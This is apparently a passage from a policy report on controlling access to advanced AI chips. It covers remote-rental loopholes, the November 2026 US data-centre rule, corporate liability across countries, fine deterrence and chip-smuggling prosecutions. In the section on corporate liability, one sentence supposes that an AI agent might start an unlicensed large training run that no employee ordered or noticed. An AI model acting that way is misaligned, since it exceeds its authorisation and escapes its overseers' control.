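A developer can train a model on chips that it rents by the hour and uses remotely. BIS stated in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip for use in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chip from a Malaysian operator.

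The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, it calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent in 2026. The rented compute would be enough for 23 simultaneous training runs of the kind described earlier, each using 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. No public register shows who rents what, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those reports.

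In January 2024, Commerce officials tried to address renting by proposing that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would have little reason to report customers they profit from.

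China's draft export rules have a similar gap because they would not cover access to a restricted model through a website or an app. Both governments built their controls around things that cross a border.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Half of it covers remote access to advanced chips, and the other half requires licences to send the chips to five countries where there is a high risk that buyers will pass them on to someone else.

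The data-centre half regulates the chips and still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. This applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer gets the computing power directly or through an intermediary. BIS will consider applications case by case.

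The rule can also apply to chips that an operator bought years earlier for other customers. Under the export regulations, a new use within the same country counts as a transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. An operator that starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese developer therefore needs a US licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale. It needs the licence even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with a small share of American content are often exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

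Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions". Like Belfield's proposed cut-off for companies that refuse oversight, this threat matters most to operators that still need more chips.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would have cost about $24 million at the 2025 price. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer with that many chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty but less than 3 per cent of Belfield's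 threshold of 10^26.

The table shows what has changed for these chips in Japan, which is not one of the five countries. It covers only cases where no customer is military or on a US blacklist.

| Transaction | Licence needed before 17 November 2023? | From then until 18 November 2026? | Since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes |
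| Sale of 2,000 to a Japanese operator that will rent them to a Chinese AI developer | No | Not under BIS's published opinions | Yes |
| The Japanese operator switches 2,000 chips from local customers to a Chinese AI developer | No | Not under BIS's published opinions | Yes, and the operator must get it |
| Sale of 500 to a Japanese operator that will rent them to a Chinese AI developer | No | Not under BIS's published opinions | No, unless linked sites take the total over the threshold |
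| Sale of 2,000 to a Japanese operator with only Japanese customers | No | No | No |

The law before November 2026 may be less settled than it appears in the table. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal.

The rule probably leaves a gap inside the United States. It is aimed at overseas data centres, and a chip that an American company installs in Virginia has not been exported. The rule would therefore seem not to cover a Chinese developer that rented chips in Virginia, though some other restriction might.

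### What operators must find out about their customers

BIS requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A company can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts.

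Suppose an Irish company asks to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka. The operator finds that the customer's owner is a Cayman Islands company, which a firm in Shenzhen owns. The ultimate parent is Chinese, so the operator needs a licence. If the Cayman company instead refuses to name its owners, the operator would take a serious risk by accepting the order. But if it names a nominee in Dubai as its owner and produces convincing papers, an honest operator might accept the order, and a dishonest one could accept it and pretend to have been fooled. BIS would need evidence from bank records, staff or intelligence to tell the two apart.

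To stop customers from splitting their orders, the rule adds together the computing power at "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. This works if one operator runs all the sites. But a customer that rented 700 chips from each of 42 unrelated operators would have enough for the run of 10^26 FLOP, although slow connections between the sites would make training harder. Each operator would see an order below the threshold and have no obvious reason to ask about the others.

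Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are also exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so an operator has to either examine what its customer is running or accept the customer's description. Customers will not want operators looking at their code and data, and a competing operator may offer to ask fewer questions.

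Chinese law could make it harder for operators to get honest answers from Chinese customers about who owns them. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures against the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If Beijing declared the rule an improper use of foreign jurisdiction under Decree 835, a Chinese customer could break Chinese law by filling in an operator's ownership questionnaire.

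### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the list of things BIS can regulate, along with exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself and punish violations, without having to identify a transfer of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. After the House vote, the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

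The House text is the broader of the two. It covers access by any foreign person, over a network, to any item under US export jurisdiction, including access through negligence. The Senate text covers only people and entities connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea, only items on BIS's main control list, and only the rental of basic infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company could avoid the Senate version by training its model on a managed platform, where the cloud provider runs more of the software, and recommends covering such platforms too.

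A wide definition could also give BIS power over the use of finished models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on rules about military and intelligence users, and it was unclear whether these covered customers who only used the models online. Anthropic shut off access to the models anyway. Clear authority over online access would be very useful for enforcing a treaty against dangerous uses of AI. It would also let officials interfere with a lot of ordinary software, which is a good reason for Congress to define the power narrowly.

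### A concentrated industry and an unsteady policy

American export controls reach so far because a few companies in a few friendly countries dominate the supply of advanced chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and most of the other essential equipment comes from the United States and Japan. A Chinese developer that can't get a licence has few other places to buy advanced chips. But each new restriction gives China another reason to build factories that use no American equipment. If it succeeds, the foreign direct product rule will not cover the chips from those factories, so buyers will not need a licence from BIS.

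In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and for similar or weaker chips. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions. Total sales of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company has sold in the United States, measured by computing power. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list any remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

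The result is hard to explain on security grounds. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' purchases outside China, so a Chinese developer had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai, where American officials would struggle to inspect them, than for a subsidiary in Japan. At about the same time, the administration also raised tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Foreign governments could reasonably question whether the policy was meant to protect security or raise revenue.

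The November rule tightened controls again. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that it appeared just as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. Operators may suspect that a later agreement with China could soften it. A September 2025 rule, for example, extended US blacklists to the affiliates of listed companies. Six weeks later, BIS suspended that rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. A data-centre operator has to decide years ahead which customers to build for, so it has little reason to turn away Chinese tenants because of a rule that may not last.

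### What a treaty body could borrow

The most useful tool is a licence condition that stays with the chip. Treaty parties could agree that anyone who buys a large number of advanced chips must accept certain conditions on their use, and that every later owner must accept the same conditions. Each party would apply the conditions under its own law. Because every party would have consented, nobody would need to argue about whether a chip has a nationality. Every country that makes advanced chips, including China, would have to take part.

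Treaty parties should not copy the American test, which depends on who the customer is. Under the November rule, an American or French company can rent 100,000 chips without saying what it intends to train. A treaty against dangerous training would have to require every large customer to disclose this. Operators would still need to trace ownership so that inspectors knew whom to hold responsible, but having a Chinese parent company would not by itself be grounds for refusing a customer.

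A treaty body could also approve data centres in advance, under a scheme like the one BIS created in October 2024. Approved foreign data centres could receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment, but their host governments had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Under a treaty, operators could get this faster supply if they accepted inspections and kept records of who used their chips. That would give honest operators an advantage over competitors that did not vet their customers. If an approved site hid a training run, other parties could hold the host government to its assurance.

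Finally, the body would need to combine reports from different operators. BIS's rule makes each operator responsible for its own customers, so a developer that spread its orders among 42 operators might escape notice. If every operator reported its larger customers and their ultimate owners to one office, that office could add up the orders. Cloud companies would object to giving a foreign or international body their customer lists, which are valuable to competitors. They might accept a system in which national authorities held the names and shared only each owner's total, with an agreed procedure for identifying anyone over the limit.

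## When can a company itself be convicted, and do penalties deter?

A chip seller that ignores a licence condition, or a developer that trains a model without permission, is usually a company. The law therefore needs a rule for deciding when a crime by staff is also a crime by the company, and countries have chosen very different rules. Countries also differ in how much they fine a guilty company, which, unlike its staff, can't be sent to prison. The size of the fine matters a great deal for AI because a forbidden model could be worth far more than an ordinary fine.

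### Whose crime is it?

Suppose a team leader at an AI developer starts a training run above a treaty's limit without a licence. She breaks company policy to beat a rival's release date, and the directors don't know. She has committed an offence, but whether the company has also committed one depends on the country.

In the United States, federal courts hold a company guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. They have done so since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for illegal rebates that its staff had given a sugar company. A policy against the crime is no defence. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an illegal boycott even though the purchasing agent responsible had defied his instructions. Some courts also add together what different employees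 know. If an engineer knew the size of a training run and a lawyer knew it had no licence, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both.

English law traditionally allowed a company to be convicted only if its "directing mind", someone at the very top, was guilty. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco of advertising a false price for washing powder because the shop's manager was too junior to count as the company. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose owners often do everything themselves. In 2018 English courts threw out fraud charges against Barclays, partly because even its chief executive had needed the board's approval for the deals. Parliament widened the rule in 2023, so a company now commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. In 2025 the government introduced a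 bill to extend this to all crimes.

Britain has also created offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it or on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes the case of Ultra Electronics, a British defence contractor. Its joint venture in Oman had hired a "fixer" to influence an airport contract, and people associated with Ultra had allegedly bribed officials in Algeria. In May 2026 Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges as long as the company keeps to its terms. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

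Germany doesn't convict companies. Skadden's *Germany Set To Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines And Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria* (2026) explains that German criminal law requires personal guilt, which a company can't have because it can't recognise that an act is wrong. Instead, the authorities can impose an administrative fine on a company under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences if one of its managers commits an offence in the company's interest or in breach of the company's duties. Section 130 makes it an offence for managers to neglect supervision that would have prevented a violation or made it much harder. Pohlmann & Company's *Effectiveness becomes law* notes that good compliance only reduces the fine under section 30, but can mean there is no offence under section 130.

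| Rule | What the authorities must show | Is the developer liable for the team leader's run? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An employee committed the crime on the job, partly for the company | Yes |
| Britain, directing mind | Someone at the very top committed it | No |
| Britain, senior manager | A senior manager committed it within their authority | Probably not, unless she ran a large part of the business |
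| Failure to prevent | Someone acting for the company committed it to benefit the company | Yes, unless the company had good enough controls |
| Germany | A manager committed it or neglected supervision | Yes, if managers had no proper control over large runs |

A failure-to-prevent offence would suit an AI treaty best because it gives developers a reason to put controls on their own clusters, such as requiring a second person's approval for any run above a certain size. Under the American rule, a company with excellent controls is just as guilty as one with none. American prosecutors do consider controls when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, but that is at their discretion.

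All of these rules assume that a person did something wrong. AI agents already do a good deal of the technical work at AI companies, and an agent might start an unlicensed run that no employee had ordered or noticed. Lawmakers could address this by making the company responsible for any unlicensed large run on its account, whoever or whatever started it.

### How treaties cope with the differences

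Article 2 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in 1999, requires each party to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials "in accordance with its legal principles", because negotiators could not have persuaded Germany to change its theory of guilt. Under article 3, a country that doesn't apply criminal law to companies must have non-criminal sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", including fines. The UN conventions against organised crime and corruption also let each party choose criminal, civil or administrative liability, and specify that a company's liability doesn't replace that of the people who committed the crime.

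This flexibility helped bring in countries with very different legal systems, but it left the size of the penalty to each government. German law caps the punitive part of a company's fine at €10 million for an intentional crime and €5 million for a negligent one. Prosecutors get around the cap by also confiscating the company's profits from the offence. Skadden cites a large carmaker that paid €1 billion in 2018 over an emissions scandal, of which only €5 million was the fine. Even confiscation on that scale mostly returns a company to where it would have been had it obeyed the law. A company that expects to lose only its illegal profits, and only if caught, has little financial reason to obey the law.

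In 2026 the German government proposed raising the caps to €40 million and €20 million, partly in response to criticism from the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, and the Bundestag first debated the bill in June. An EU anti-corruption directive that took effect in May 2026 requires member states to set maximum company fines of at least 3 or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, depending on the offence, or fixed amounts of at least €24 million or €40 million. Governments may choose the fixed amount, even though the percentage would allow much larger fines for big firms. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, 5 per cent would be €500 million, more than 12 times the €40 million alternative. An AI treaty should require the maximum fine to be at least the higher of the two amounts.

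Time limits on prosecution can also undermine a treaty. Italy gives prosecutors 15 years to pursue individuals for foreign bribery but only five to pursue companies, according to the National Law Review, and in one case people stood trial after the time limit for charging their company had run out. A forbidden training run might stay secret for years, so the limit should start when the authorities discover it.

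### The record on foreign bribery

By the end of 2024, the parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had criminally sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). The company total averages about 12 a year, across countries responsible for more than two-thirds of world exports. The parties had imposed another 201 sanctions through administrative and civil proceedings. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never sanctioned anyone. Much of the increase in sanctions since 2021 came from cases against companies, probably because prosecutors now settle more of them without a trial. New criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

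Nobody knows how many bribes companies paid in that time, so these numbers can't show whether the convention reduced bribery, but they do show that many governments passed a law and then hardly used it. Belgium has extended corporate liability since 2013, but no company faced sanctions in those years and courts convicted only five individuals, according to the Belga News Agency's *OECD* report on the country's latest review.

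The Working Group cannot penalise a government. Its members review one another's laws and cases, and no country can veto the findings or keep them secret. According to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of one meeting, the group decided to write to ministers in Norway and Spain, rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient, and summoned Denmark's ambassador because the country's reports were late. Denmark apologised. Such pressure works best on governments that want to avoid embarrassment.

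At the same meeting, in March 2025, the group faced a much larger problem, a pause on new foreign bribery cases in the United States. Under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), the United States had long brought more of these cases than any other country. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases for 180 days, with possible exceptions, and to review the existing ones. He wanted to prevent enforcement that "harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". Under Article 5 of the convention, investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest". Other parties expressed concern and asked the United States to report back in June.

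The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) resumed enforcement in June 2025 on narrower terms. A senior official must now approve every new investigation, and prosecutors are to favour cases that involve drug cartels, national security or harm to identifiable American companies. Prosecutors are not to choose targets by nationality, but a test based on harm to American companies will pick out their foreign competitors more often. The department closed half of its existing bribery cases in the review, according to Nicodemus's *After a six-month enforcement pause, DOJ will again pursue FCPA investigations*.

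Parker, Holtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *FCPA Year-in-Review*, counted seven Justice Department actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 2025, two of them against companies, and none by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also enforces the law. It was the lowest total since their firm began counting in 2010. The department continued to pursue corporate crime in general, and its Fraud Section brought more corporate cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to the law firm Cahill. It has also reached a bribery settlement with one company in 2026, the grain and feed supplier Scoular. But the American cases in Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) are all against individuals.

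One president was therefore able to weaken the convention's main enforcer without leaving the treaty or changing the statute. Other countries have taken over a little of the enforcement. Brazil, for example, settled with a Swiss maker of banknote-printing equipment in October 2026. Other countries could do less under an AI treaty, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. If either government stopped prosecuting its own companies, no other country would have the same access to their offices, records and executives. The treaty would need to provide a response, such as letting the other parties stop selling chips to that country's developers.

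### Export penalties and the Cadence case

American export-control penalties, which enforce American policy rather than a treaty, are much larger than Germany's fines. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also cancel a company's licences and bar it from handling American exports. If the violation is wilful, it is a crime, and a court can fine a company up to $1 million, or twice its gain under a general sentencing law, and imprison a person for up to 20 years.

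The best recent example of a company pleading guilty is Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*, the customer in the case was China's National University of Defense Technology, which trains and does research for the Chinese military. The United States put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to organisations on the list. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the customer name Central South CAD Center. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) records at least 59 exports before the company ended the relationship in September 2020.

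Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to break export-control law. It would pay a $95 million penalty to BIS and forfeit $45 million in the criminal case, for a net total of $140.6 million. It received only a 20 per cent reduction because it had not fully cooperated with investigators, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

The American rule on employees' crimes was useful in this case because prosecutors did not need to prove that Cadence's directors in California had approved the sales. The company admitted that staff of its Chinese subsidiary had acted knowingly. But the plea came nearly five years after the last of those exports, and the university kept whatever it had designed in the meantime. The total penalty was also only about 3 per cent of Cadence's 2024 revenue of $4.6 billion.

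### How large does a fine have to be?

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is greater than the gain from the crime. If a seller could make a $60 million profit by illegally exporting $300 million worth of chips, the maximum civil penalty would be twice the value of the sale, or $600 million. The expected penalty would exceed the profit only if the chance of paying it were above 10 per cent (60/600).

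That seems achievable, but companies rarely pay the maximum. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives without a licence. The legal maximum was about $2.2 billion. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine that size would deter a company that thought it had a 50 per cent chance of paying, but perhaps not one that thought the chance was 40 per cent. If most of the $45 million Cadence forfeited was profit, which is plausible because software costs little to copy, its total of $140.6 million would deter only a company that thought its chance of paying was at least about a third.

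Many companies may think their chances are better than that. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of frauds at large listed American companies normally come to light. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because the clients' new auditors checked their books with unusual care. Illegal exports may be easier or harder to detect than accounting fraud, and some violators escape a penalty even after detection. Delay also helps violators. To a company that discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, a $600 million fine five years from now is equivalent to $373 million today, which raises the chance of a penalty needed to deter it from 10 per cent to 16 per cent.

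A penalty of twice the transaction's value would do much less to deter a forbidden training run. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier would cost about $200 million in rented chips, so the penalty would be $400 million. Suppose the developer expects the model to be worth $10 billion after costs. This is a guess, but a modest one next to the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025. A developer certain to pay the penalty would still keep 96 per cent of the gain.

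| Chance of paying | Fine needed to cancel a $60 million gain | Fine needed to cancel a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 million | $10 billion |
| 50% | $120 million | $20 billion |
| 33% | $180 million | $30 billion |
| 10% | $600 million | $100 billion |

No court is likely to impose the larger fines in the right-hand column, and few developers could pay them. A start-up that has raised $3 billion can't lose more than $3 billion, so a fine above that amount doesn't deter it any further. The EU AI Act's fines are far too small to deter developers.

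Taking the model away would help much more. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. If the authorities deleted our developer's model as soon as they found it, the developer would gain nothing and would lose both the $200 million it had spent and the $400 million fine. It would still go ahead if it thought the chance of discovery was below 94 per cent. With deletion and a $10 billion fine, that threshold falls to about 50 per cent. A competent government could probably achieve a higher chance of discovery than that while such a run still needs 29,000 chips. But deletion works only if inspectors arrive before someone copies the files, so spending money on finding training runs early would probably deter more than raising fines.

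The calculation underestimates how likely some companies are to comply. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, and a convicted company can lose customers, staff and government contracts. For other companies, the calculation overestimates compliance. A developer that believed the first company to build superintelligence would dominate the world economy might accept almost any fine.

### Sanctions other than fines

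Losing a licence can halt a company's operations even when a large fine hasn't. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, agreed in 2017 to pay $892 million for illegally sending American technology to Iran and North Korea, and then lied to the US government about disciplining the staff involved. In April 2018 BIS cut it off from American parts, and within weeks the company stopped its main operations. The sanction was so severe that Xi Jinping raised it with President Trump, who had it lifted that summer in return for another $1 billion, a new board and outside compliance monitors. A government that cut off a frontier AI developer's chip supply would come under similar pressure to relent.

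Dissolution is harsher still, and prosecutors have been wary of it since a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The firm gave up its American auditing business, which had employed about 28,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the crime. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, too late to save the firm. Dissolving an AI developer would also leave someone else with its chips, models and staff. A court would first have to order the forbidden model destroyed, or a buyer might acquire it.

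Both problems make governments lenient towards companies they depend on. The British authorities said they settled with Ultra Electronics partly because convicting a large defence contractor could harm the public. The 2025 American guidelines tell prosecutors to consider, throughout an investigation, disruption to a company's lawful business and the effect on its employees. A frontier developer whose models ran in ministries, hospitals and armed forces would have an even stronger argument for leniency.

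Appointing a monitor, an independent expert whom the company must admit and pay, avoids most of that damage. After a forbidden run, a monitor with technical staff could check every large job on the developer's clusters for several years. But monitoring lasts only as long as the government wants it to. In 2022, Stericycle, an American waste company, accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and two years of monitoring over bribes in Latin America. The Justice Department ended the agreement early, in April 2025. Anderson's *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* describes early endings to other settlements and monitorships as part of the same retreat from enforcement.

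The threat of prison directly affects the people who make a company's decisions. Shareholders pay a company's fine, often after the executives responsible have left with their bonuses, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. An executive's guilt is hard to prove, though, because in a large company the people who know about a violation may be several levels below those with the power to stop it. Prosecutors sometimes charge individuals but not the company, as they did in the smuggling case involving servers from Super Micro.

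American food law allows executives to be convicted of violations they did not intend. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. His fine was $250. Courts would be uneasy about long prison sentences without proof of intent, so an AI law might create two offences. A named executive would certify the size and licence of every large training run and face a modest penalty for failing to check them. Knowingly signing a false certificate would carry a prison term, and the signature would make that offence much easier to prove.

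Prosecutions of individuals have had uneven results, even where the law is strong. A former finance director at Stericycle pleaded guilty in May 2026 to a conspiracy involving about $10.5 million in bribes, and a judge sentenced him to time served and a $225,000 fine. The aircraft maintenance company BizJet settled in 2012, and the Justice Department announced charges against Jald Jensen, a sales manager there, in 2013. Police did not find him until May 2026, in Panama, and he pleaded guilty that October.

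## How are individuals and procurement networks prosecuted?

A broker who buys controlled goods for someone else may own little more than a bank account and a company registration. Fining the company achieves little, so governments try to prosecute the people behind it. They prosecuted suppliers of chemical and nuclear weapons programmes long before AI chip smuggling began, and the results varied widely.

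### Van Anraat and the Khan network

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but Italy released him and he moved to Baghdad. He returned to the Netherlands in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the case had taken so long.

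The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. Prosecutors had shown that he knew what Iraq would make from his chemical, but not that he knew the regime meant to destroy part of the Kurdish population. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when he made his deliveries, but the Netherlands could try him because its own law already covered Dutch citizens who helped commit war crimes abroad.

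Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest and never stood trial.

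Most of A. Q. Khan's suppliers were also punished lightly. Malaysia held B. S. A. Tahir, who managed much of the network's business from Dubai, for four years without trial and then released him. In South Africa, the engineer Gerhard Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended sentence. The first trial of another engineer, Gotthard Lerch, collapsed in a dispute over evidence that the prosecution had not disclosed. A German court sentenced him in 2008 to five and a half years, much of which he had already spent in custody. Three members of the Tinner family in Switzerland accepted convictions in 2012, but none had to go back to prison.

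Secrecy was one reason for the light sentences. The Tinners had worked with the CIA, and before the case reached court, the Swiss government destroyed many of their files, including designs for nuclear weapons. The suppliers had also divided the work among several countries, so each court saw only part of it.

Van Anraat was a Dutch citizen in a Dutch prison, and the harm his chemical had done was clear. People accused of smuggling AI chips are more like Khan's suppliers. They operate in several countries, and the destination country's government has little desire to help prosecute them.

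### The AI chip cases

American prosecutors have brought at least six cases since the summer of 2025 over AI chips allegedly bound for China, and Taiwan has brought a related one. The American cases enforce U.S. export controls, not a treaty. The table relies on Justice Department announcements, press reports and, for Taiwan, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Everything in the table is an allegation except the guilty pleas.

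| Case | Value or quantity cited | Accused | Charges | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (*United States v. Liaw*) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of servers diverted | Super Micro co-founder, manager in its Taiwan office, broker, alleged financier | Conspiracy to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Broker pleaded guilty; co-founder pleaded not guilty; two are fugitives |
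| Los Angeles (Lui) | More than $300 million of servers | Owner of a technology company | Three counts, including conspiracy to break export controls | Arrested October 2026 |
| Houston | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Trader, his company, heads of two other firms | Smuggling and export offences | Trader and company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Two people who allegedly ran the firm | Export offences | Arrested August 2025 |
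| Tampa | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people | Export offences, smuggling and others | Indicted November 2025 |
| Thailand route (Zheng, Kelly and English) | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Three alleged buyers | Conspiracy to smuggle and to break export controls | Charged March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly sent to China | Nine people | Not given by EconoTimes | Indicted August 2026 |

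The New York case is the largest. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that it sent many of them to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. They also allege that the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff with false records and, when auditors visited, with equipment that did not work.

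The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

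On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, in an indictment that the Justice Department announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and helped coordinate their shipment to China. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the alleged recipients included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao faces the same three conspiracy charges as Liaw and Chang.

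The second-largest case became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026) identifies the firm as Earthmade Computer and reports that about $176 million of the money moved by wire transfer.

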